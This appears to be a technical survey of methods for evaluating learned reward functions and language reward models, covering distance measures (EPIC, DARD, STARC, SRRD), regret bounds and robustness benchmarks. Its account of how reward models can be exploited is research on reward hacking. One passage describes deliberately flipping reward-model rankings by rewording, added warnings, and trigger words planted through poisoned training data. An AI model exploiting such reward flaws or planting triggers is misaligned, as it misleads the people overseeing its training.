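Like the theorem on discount factors, most of these results show only that a harmful reward function *could* fit the data. A network that has learned to score common kinds of dangerous advice correctly will often recognise a rare kind too. Skalse and Abate describe how to make this argument precise. If the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple reward functions, a guarantee need only cover simple ones. Whether human preferences are simple in the relevant sense is a separate question.

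Ordinary errors can be frequent and still do little harm. Suppose true rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent errors with the same spread. Its pairwise accuracy is only 75%, but the best penalised policy still raises the average true reward by 1/β, which is 1 point at β = 1. The reward model's average score rises by 2 points, so half the apparent gain is real. The earlier reward model, which was 99.8% accurate, lowered the true reward by 9.6 points at the same β.

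The difference is that the 99.8% accurate model's one mistake was to give a terrible response the highest score of all. Since training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, a reward model's average error is less informative than its errors on the responses it scores highest. To find those errors, people have to judge the trained policy's responses. At β = 1, almost any sample would include the dangerous advice, but at β = 5, where it appears in about 7 of every 1,000 responses, a sample of 100 would miss it nearly half the time.

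## Distances between reward functions and their tests in simulated tasks

Researchers can judge a policy's responses only after training it. In a simulated task, they write the true reward themselves, so they can compare a learned reward function with it before training any policy. For this comparison, several groups have proposed distances that should be small when two reward functions rank policies similarly.

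The usual way to test a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it makes a correct reward function look bad if training fails, and can also make a wrong one look good. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

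### Removing shaping and scale

Subtracting one reward function from another at each transition gives a misleading distance because it counts scaling and potential shaping as differences. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance from Gleave and colleagues, removes both before comparing the functions.

Suppose a system has a left and a right position, and at each step it either stays or moves. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it ends a step on the right. A second reward function adds shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 on the right and 0 on the left.

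| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after EPIC's first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Stay right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first stage replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states, independent of each other, and A is a random action. A potential at s lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). It therefore lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels it. The term for s′ cancels the potential of the state the system reaches, and the last term removes the constant that remains.

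In the example, the average shaped reward is 5 for leaving the left position, −5 for leaving the right position and 0 overall. The reward for the step from left to right becomes 10 − 0.9 × 5 − 5 − 0 = 0.5, the same value the original rewards give.

The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

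D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not affect a correlation, so it does not change the distance. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Without the first stage, the original and shaped rewards in the table have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38, even though they rank all policies identically.

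Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated object that accelerates along a line towards a target. For rewards that differed only by shaping, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001. Two simpler distances they devised for comparison gave 0.56 and 0.58. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes, and shaping distorts it when the potential differs between starting states. The second searches for the closest equivalent reward function, but the search was inaccurate and took 31 hours, while EPIC took less than two.

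EPIC can also distinguish between reward functions that the rollout method cannot. On a three-by-three grid, two reward functions had the same best route when every move succeeded, but under one of them the route ran beside a cliff with a reward of −4. If the system sometimes slips, the best routes differ. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions was 0.27.

### The regret bound and its coverage constant

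Gleave and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal under the learned reward, its regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true rewards. The coverage constant K has to be large enough that, for every transition and every time step, K times the transition's probability in the coverage distribution is at least its probability under the best policy for either reward function. If the coverage distribution matches those policies exactly at every step, K is 1. If one of them constantly makes a transition that has a probability of one in a million in the coverage distribution, K is about a million.

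Regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, whatever the transition probabilities, provided K stays finite. But the bound seldom gives a useful number. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.95. Returns then lie between −20 and 20, so regret can never exceed 40, and the bound improves on that only if D is below 1/(8K). With K = 1, the distance must be below 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 4,096 under uniform coverage, and the distance would then have to be below 0.00003.

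To show how much the coverage distribution matters, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage for PointMaze, a task in which an object must travel around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the object's route, where the reward is higher than at the goal. With transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017. With transitions from an expert policy, which was even less likely to visit the spot, it was 0.00005. A mixture of the two policies gave 0.397, because the expert's moves took the object around the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal.

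Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. The bound still holds because K is enormous when the coverage distribution rarely includes the place the trained policy goes to. The mixture revealed the problem partly because an expert policy for the true task was available. A developer who had such a policy would have less need for a learned reward.

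### Moving the wall

Gleave and colleagues also used PointMaze to test whether a small distance predicts success after the environment changes. They learned reward functions in the original maze, measured their distances there, and then trained policies from scratch in both that maze and a version with the wall moved. They learned one reward function from comparisons of trajectories, which a program made using the true reward, and another from direct labels of the true reward.

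Two more reward functions came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward function together. The reward function learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from an expert's, and the policy learns to remove the difference. One of the two reward functions depends only on the state, and the other depends on both the state and the action.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
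|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The reward functions learned from labels and comparisons were close to the true reward and still produced good policies after the wall moved. The two learned adversarially were far from the true reward and produced poor policies in both mazes. However, the policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards returned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. Those rewards were adequate for the transitions their own policies made, but not for training a new policy that started elsewhere.

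The distances separated good reward functions from bad ones but did not rank them precisely. Under mixed coverage, Mirage was slightly closer to the true reward than the state-only adversarial reward, but it led to a lower return. After the wall moved, the reward learned from comparisons outperformed the true reward. Each return is an average over nine training runs, so some of these differences probably reflect how well training went.

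### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's first stage treats S and S′ as independent, so it needs rewards for steps between arbitrary pairs of states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains no such steps, so a learned reward function scores them arbitrarily, and the error affects the distance.

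Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The last term can still pair two states that do not follow each other, but these states are usually close together. The second stage computes the same correlation as EPIC.

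Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where the system has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a target. They computed the distances below from transitions generated by random actions.

| Task and reward function | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: shaped true reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 |
| Balls: same, with noise on impossible steps | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
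| Balls: learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Balls: learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: shaped true reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 |
| Reacher: same, with noise on impossible steps | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: learned from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the reward learned from labels and the true reward was nearly as large as it would be for an unrelated reward, although policies trained on that learned reward did as well as those trained on the shaped true reward. When Wulfe and colleagues added random, mostly impossible steps to the learned reward's training data, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which is good evidence that impossible steps had caused the large distance. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two learned rewards in the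 wrong order.

Wulfe and colleagues made Bouncing Balls a hard test for EPIC by choosing inputs for the reward network that would make the network's scores unreliable on impossible steps. DARD ranked the learned rewards correctly in both tasks, but the size of a DARD distance is hard to interpret. In Bouncing Balls, a distance of 0.110 corresponded to a loss of about a tenth of the return, while in Reacher a smaller distance of 0.064 corresponded to a loss of more than half.

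DARD also works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as when a robot is rewarded for being close to a goal and moves only a tiny distance at each step. The differences DARD measures are then so small that noise in the reward model can dominate them. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD.

### STARC and a two-sided guarantee

Skalse and colleagues designed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances, to be zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment. By the theorem on policy orderings, these distances must ignore differences due to S'-redistribution as well as shaping and scale.

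To calculate a STARC distance, the researcher first chooses any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and finds V(s), the expected return from each state s under that policy. Each reward then becomes

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

with the average taken over the states S′ that can really follow s and a. Averaging removes S'-redistribution. In the tutoring example, rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure become the same as rewards of 0.5 and 2. The V terms remove shaping, because a potential of Φ(s) lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s). With two positions and the shaped rewards, a random policy has V = 5 on the left and −5 on the right, so the step from left to right becomes 10 − 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 once more.

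The second step divides all the adjusted rewards by their overall size, for example the square root of the sum of their squares. The third measures the distance between the two rescaled reward functions. With the same square-root measure, the distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 1.41 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d is both sound and complete. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the learned reward. A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

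J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

The left side is the true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂, and the bracketed term is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. If U were 2, a distance of 0.05 would limit the loss to 10% of that gap. Soundness covers any two policies, so it applies even when training doesn't reach the best policy.

A distance d is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies where the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. A large distance then means that the learned reward badly misranks some pair of policies. Completeness also requires the distance between two reward functions to be zero if all policies tie under both.

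Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, which Skalse and colleagues take to mean that nobody can substantially improve on STARC. Their theorems show that these constants exist for each environment but do not give their values, so a STARC distance does not translate directly into a percentage of lost return.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even when policies hardly differ in return. For example, if actions have almost no influence on what happens next, every policy may earn nearly the same return. A loss that is tiny compared with the rewards can then be most of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC also gives a positive distance to reward functions that differ only by S'-redistribution.

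DARD has a similar weakness. Skalse and colleagues describe three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle, whatever the system does. Two reward functions both give 0 for every possible step but differ on impossible ones. Every policy earns a total of 0 under both functions, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

### Random environments and Reacher

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances track regret by comparing 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They tried 223 measures, most of which combined a way to remove shaping, a way to normalise and a way to measure the difference between the rewards.

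| Method, with the square-root measure throughout | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |

If these are ordinary linear correlations, EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for 73%. Replacing squares with absolute values in STARC's last two steps raised its correlation to 0.873. The choice of calculation mattered far more for EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.052 when it used the largest single reward and the largest single gap. With the same normalisation and measure, STARC's way of adjusting rewards beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 comparisons.

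Reacher has continuous states and actions, so the distance could only be estimated from samples. The table compares the true reward with four handwritten ones.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated STARC distance | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

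The estimated distances are in the right order, but an equivalent reward function appears almost two-thirds as far away as a random one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise in the estimate always adds to the distance. That explains why the equivalent reward function is at 0.90 instead of 0, but not why the exact opposite is below 2. Independent noise in two normalised reward functions makes them look less related, which pulls every distance towards 1.41 and is consistent with both errors. Whatever the cause, such estimates can rank candidate reward functions in one task but cannot show that any of them is close to the true one.

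### One environment or many

EPIC and STARC measure different things, so in the tutoring example STARC gives a distance of 0 between the two reward functions while EPIC gives a positive distance. The difference that EPIC detects doesn't matter if the students never change, but it does if weaker students arrive, because the two reward functions then value the explanation differently.

A distance computed without the environment's dynamics cannot be complete. Gleave and colleagues point out that when the next state is random regardless of what the system does, all policies can earn the same return, and in that case even a badly wrong reward function causes no regret.

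Skalse and colleagues do not regard this as a serious limitation, since a researcher can calculate STARC from samples of the environment in which the policy will run. That is a good answer for a robot with a reliable simulator, but a weaker one for a system whose future users or surroundings nobody can sample yet. EPIC's bound covers such systems, but calculating EPIC requires the learned reward's scores on steps that never happened in training, and Wulfe and colleagues found those scores unreliable. EPIC's wider guarantee is therefore most useful for hand-written reward functions and least useful for neural networks.

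Skalse and colleagues did not run the same test on STARC, because their experiments used only random and hand-written reward functions. Both distances also assume a fixed discount factor, and neither guarantee applies if the developer trains with a different one.

### Data with missing transitions

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies what happens when a dataset contains only a small share of the possible transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but a system that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

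EPIC's usual estimate of an average reward divides by the full number of transitions being averaged, including those with no recorded reward. Suppose the average covers steps from one state to eight others, but the data contain only two of those steps. The sum of the two rewards divided by eight includes only a quarter of the state's potential. If that potential is 20, the calculation cancels 5 and leaves 15.

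Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated eight states with random potentials, so that a perfect method would give a particular step the same adjusted reward every time. The standard deviation of EPIC's adjusted reward was 0 with full data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four averages to the formula, based on the states that follow each step in the data and the states that follow those. The extra terms cancel most of the leftover potentials without requiring the data to cover every pair of states. The researchers also prove that the regret shrinks to zero as the SRRD does.

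A second theorem limits how much shaping each of the three methods can leave behind, relative to the largest possible size of the adjusted reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limits are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. SRRD's lower limit is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because working through the formulas gives a worst case of at most 2M for all three. The limits differ because this worst case is divided by the adjusted reward's maximum size, which is larger for formulas with more terms. The theorem also assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions that are likely under the dynamics.

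The simulations are better evidence. On a 20-by-20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues drew samples from two equivalent reward functions, and SRRD's distance approached zero with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD needed. They then used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward function, in seven settings that included video games, robot arms and hospital records. Across 28 combinations of setting and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. This identification task tests whether a distance can group similar reward functions, not whether it predicts regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues left out STARC because calculating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances are supposed to avoid.

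### Retraining from scratch

A more direct test is to freeze a learned reward and train a new policy on it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* because most research reports results only for the policy trained alongside the reward, as with the adversarial rewards in PointMaze. That original policy trains on each version of the reward function in turn, while a new policy starts with random behaviour and trains only on the last version.

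McKinney and colleagues' main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The reward function learned from 2,000 comparisons of short fragments, which a program answered with Bradley-Terry noise. They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training raised the original policy's true return but lowered that of new policies. Each setting had ten learned reward functions, with five new policies per reward function.

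The likely cause is that the comparisons contain few examples of bad or middling movement, because a policy that trains longer between rounds of comparisons soon produces mostly good running. The reward function then gives little guidance to a new policy that cannot yet run. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the data alone.

The mechanism is clearer in a second task, a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half, where the system earns reward, from an outside half. The original policy mostly stays inside, so the data include little about the outside, and a single reward network sometimes scores an outside square higher than any inside square. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks,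 every new policy did at least as well as its original. The networks made different errors outside, so averaging reduced the falsely high scores there. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the problem.

EPIC did not always predict these results. On a smaller grid, the distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but new policies performed as well as before. This is consistent with the regret bound, which limits the harm from a small distance but does not imply that a large one does harm.

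*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results from retraining. The researchers corrected flawed reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, then trained new policies from different random starts. These policies came close to the best possible performance. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. The repaired reward was therefore reliable only for policies trained for about as long as those used to correct it, and the researchers recommend training for the same number of steps.

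### Language reward models

The papers that introduced EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD report no experiments on language reward models. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention reward functions for large language models only as a subject for future work.

The calculation would be simple for a chat model that receives one score per response. Shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, so subtracting each prompt's average score removes it. The distance then depends on the correlation between the remaining scores. Unlike pairwise accuracy, it would change if a reward model scaled its scores differently for different prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts each have two equally common responses, with true rewards of 1 and −1. If a reward model doubles the scores for one prompt, its accuracy is still 100%, but the correlation drops to 0.95 and the distance is 0.16.

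The distance would also respond to the size of rare errors. In the dangerous-advice example, suppose the reward model gives the advice a score of 10 when its true reward is −10, but perfectly scores the other responses, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The distance is 0.30 if the advice makes up one response in a thousand, but only 0.01 if it makes up one in a million. Even then, training without a penalty would choose the advice every time.

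When reward models score each step of a response separately, EPIC would have to treat unrelated texts as if one continued the other. DARD and STARC fit text better because the result of adding a word to a text is known without a learned model of the environment.

Nobody has the true reward for language, so Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data and measuring other reward models against it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a model 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Establishing that the stand-in is that close would require people's judgments of how much better one response is than another, which ordinary comparison data rarely contain.

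## Tests of language reward models on changed inputs

Researchers usually test a language reward model on pairs of responses where they know which one is better. They change the prompt or the responses in a way that shouldn't affect which is better, then count how often the reward model's ranking flips. These tests don't require training the reward model or a policy, so they take little enough compute to run on dozens of models.

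LeVine and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also cites a study that Shen and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. They called such flips reward inconsistency and found that this inconsistency made the trained language models worse.

### Four measures

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and response A is the best of four. A reward model scores the responses once with the original prompt and once with a reworded one.

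| | A (best) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reworded prompt | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With the original prompt, A scores higher than C and D but lower than B, so pairwise accuracy is two out of three. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of prompts on which the best response gets the highest score. This prompt fails in its original wording and passes when reworded. Ranking consistency is the share of prompts on which every rewording produces the same full ranking. This prompt fails because A and B swap places.

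Calibration compares the reward model's predicted probabilities with people's choices. B's lead of 0.5 under the original prompt corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that people prefer B. If the model is well calibrated, people choose the favoured response in about 62% of comparisons with that lead.

Scores from tests with different formats are hard to compare. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests each correct response against three wrong ones, mostly with new prompts written by people. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The format could account for much of that drop even if the new prompts were no harder, because a model that was right in 90% of independent comparisons would rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time.

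### Rewording, noise and translation

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the inputs of leading reward models in ways that preserve the meaning or the ranking of the responses. Even minor changes greatly reduced accuracy, sometimes to well below the 50% expected from guessing. In those cases, the models usually gave the worse response the higher score.

Wu and colleagues then trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions and also helped with other kinds of change. When they used these reward models for alignment, the outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with an ordinary reward model.

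A change can also shrink the gap between two scores without reversing their order, which accuracy doesn't detect. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measure confidence, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the better response. For each pair, they calculate how much confidence drops after the change. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.5. To check whether chance could explain a result, they randomly flip the signs of the drops many times and count how often this produces a result at least as strong.

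They applied ten changes to 26 reward models. The table counts the models whose confidence dropped significantly on chat questions, at the 5% level.

| Change | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Prompt: formatting for emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt: extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt: irrelevant username | 12 |
| Prompt: irrelevant web link | 13 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 |
| Responses: longer and more detailed | 4 |
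| Responses: Markdown structure | 9 |
| Responses: synonyms | 20 |
| Responses: translation | 22 |
| Responses: translation and Markdown structure | 11 |

Of 260 tests, 107 showed significant drops, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Only four models had no significant drops. Translation affected all of the other 22, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.74.

Translation affected half as many models when it was combined with extra detail and structure. Longer responses also raised the average confidence of half the models. Expanding two responses adds content and may widen the difference in quality between them, so part of the effect may come from a real change in the responses.

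Effect size can also be misleading. If a change lowered confidence by 0.1 percentage points on half the pairs and by 0.3 on the other half, the effect size would be 2, higher than any in the chat results, yet almost no rankings would flip. Conversely, a reward model that gave every response the same score would always have a confidence of 50% and pass every test. Zang and colleagues found few significant drops on maths and code and concluded that reward models are robust in objective domains. But this test can't distinguish a robust model from one that barely separates right answers from wrong ones, because the second model's confidence is low to begin with and has little room to drop.

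*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes ways to deliberately flip a reward model's ranking of two responses. A flip counts only if people still prefer the same response after the change. One method finds the words that most affect each response's score, uses GPT-4o to reword only those, and repeats until the ranking flips. Another adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. A third adds a trigger word to the prompt, which works if an attacker has tampered with the reward model's training data.

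A successful search proves that a flip is possible but doesn't show how often one would happen by accident. Some of the changes may also affect what people prefer. In one example, the better answer to when the Declaration of Independence was signed is August 2, 1776. The changed version adds a warning that the answer may be harmful or misleading, which would give a reader who doesn't know the date good reason to trust it less.

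The paper also proposes a repair that needs no retraining. The repair uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal state into many separate features, to find the features that the changed inputs activate unusually strongly. Suppressing those features restored many of the correct rankings.

### Changes that should alter the ranking

A reward model should sometimes rank the same responses differently when the prompt changes, because users want different things. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote four prompts per task, each suited to one response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt has two paraphrases,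 which should leave the ranking unchanged.

A reward model that ignored these requests would rank the four responses the same way every time. Its ranking consistency would be 100%, but its pairwise accuracy would be 50% and its best-of-four accuracy 25%, the same as guessing.

Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. In the table below, Skywork is a purpose-built reward model, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek are general language models prompted to act as judges.

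| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 70% | 49% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 68% | 47% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each separately | 58% | 35% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each separately | 53% | 29% | 42% |

The first two models are about equally accurate, but Qwen3's ranking is much less stable under paraphrase. Even Skywork changed its order in 42% of cases. This measure is strict because a swap between the third and fourth responses counts as a failure, even though best-of-n sampling would still pick the same response.

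Skywork had a pairwise accuracy of 70% and a best-of-four accuracy of 49%. Independent errors would give a best-of-four accuracy of only 34%, so its errors must be concentrated on certain prompts. A smaller language model that scored each response separately had a pairwise accuracy of 44%, which is below chance. Ties are a likely reason, because Zhou and Li count them as errors and a judge that gives coarse scores will produce many.

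A broader test is to change the whole dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of comparisons about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other sets about the same quality. A small model learned from existing preference labels, then labelled new comparisons to train a larger model, imitating a future in which people supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. Le and colleagues report how much more accurate the larger model is than the small one.

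Improvement on the training dataset did not reliably carry over to other datasets. A Qwen model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons beat its small teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another, RAIL. Conversely, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 with a method called SEAM was 15.67 points worse than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but 9.95 and 6.25 points better on two other datasets.

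Le and colleagues propose penalising the larger model if its internal representations move too far from those it had before this training. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. It did not always help, and one Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.61 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

A reward model may transfer poorly because it learned quirks of its training data or because the annotators of the two datasets had different standards. In the second case, no single ranking is right for both datasets, so a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model is flawed.

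### Disagreement over one-word answers

Reward models can also disagree with each other about the same inputs. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

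The rankings were positively correlated but differed widely, even between two models from the same developer. One of these models ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" at the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other gave high scores to "freedom" and its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses used for training.

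Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive or negative each word was, this was still true of five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" and eight for the "worst thing".

The scores also differed in scale between models, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 for one and less than 0.04 for another. If scores for ordinary responses differ as much in scale, the same KL penalty weight β would barely restrain training with the first model and would prevent almost all change with the second.

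One-word answers are unlike most of the text these reward models were trained on, and many of the tokens aren't words. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much the models disagree about normal answers. They are more relevant to reinforcement learning, which can push a policy toward unusual text that scores well.

### Scale and timing

Pairwise accuracy, best-of-n accuracy and ranking consistency depend only on the order of the scores for each prompt. They would stay the same if the scores doubled for some prompts but not others, or if scores of 0, 1 and 3 became 0, 1 and 1.5, the change that reversed the ranking of two policies.

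Calibration depends on reward scale. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If people prefer one response over another 75% of the time and the reward model predicts 75%, its Brier score is 0.19. Multiplying the difference between the two responses' rewards by ten raises the prediction to almost 100% and the Brier score to 0.25, the same as always predicting 50%.

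*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports Brier scores for a reward model's ranking of 20 language models instead of single responses. Each language model is a policy, so this is closer to a test of policy ordering. However, the paper ranks the language models by how often their responses win, which ignores the size of each win. In the three-response example, policy A, which always gives the middle response, and policy B, which gives the lowest or the highest, would each win half of their comparisons, although B has the higher average true reward.

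The confidence measure of Zang and colleagues also depends on the scale of the scores, so two reward models with identical rankings could get different results. If a change to the input shrinks the gap between two scores from 12 to 8, confidence hardly drops, staying above 99.9%. If the same model's scores were all divided by 8, the gap would shrink from 1.5 to 1 and confidence would fall from 82% to 73%.

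A small part of RewardBench 2 tests the relative spacing of scores. It has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Scores of 3 for red, 2.6 for green and 1 for brown, which is wrong, pass the test. Raising red to 6 keeps the order but fails the test, because the gap between red and green is now 3.4, while the gap between green and brown is still 1.6. Multiplying all three scores by 10 doesn't change the result, so the test can't detect a change in overall scale or in the relative scale of different prompts.

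None of these studies varies the timing of rewards. In all of them, the reward model scores each complete response once, so even changes that lengthen a response don't alter when the reward arrives. For a model that scores separate reasoning steps, a simple test would be to split one step of a solution into two and check whether the solution's total score still ranks it correctly against other solutions.

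### Whether test scores predict training results

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores led to larger gains on code and maths. This is expected because best-of-n sampling and accuracy both depend only on how a reward model orders the responses.

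Averages can hide weak areas, however. In tests by Frick and colleagues, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct answer in 73% of pairs of maths solutions but only 44% of pairs of programs. If a reward model is usually wrong, giving it more responses to choose from can make its choice worse. For many of the models they tested, the chosen program eventually got worse as more programs were sampled.

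Frick and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict the results of training. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranked 16 responses, and the training pair consisted of its top choice and another response picked at random. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

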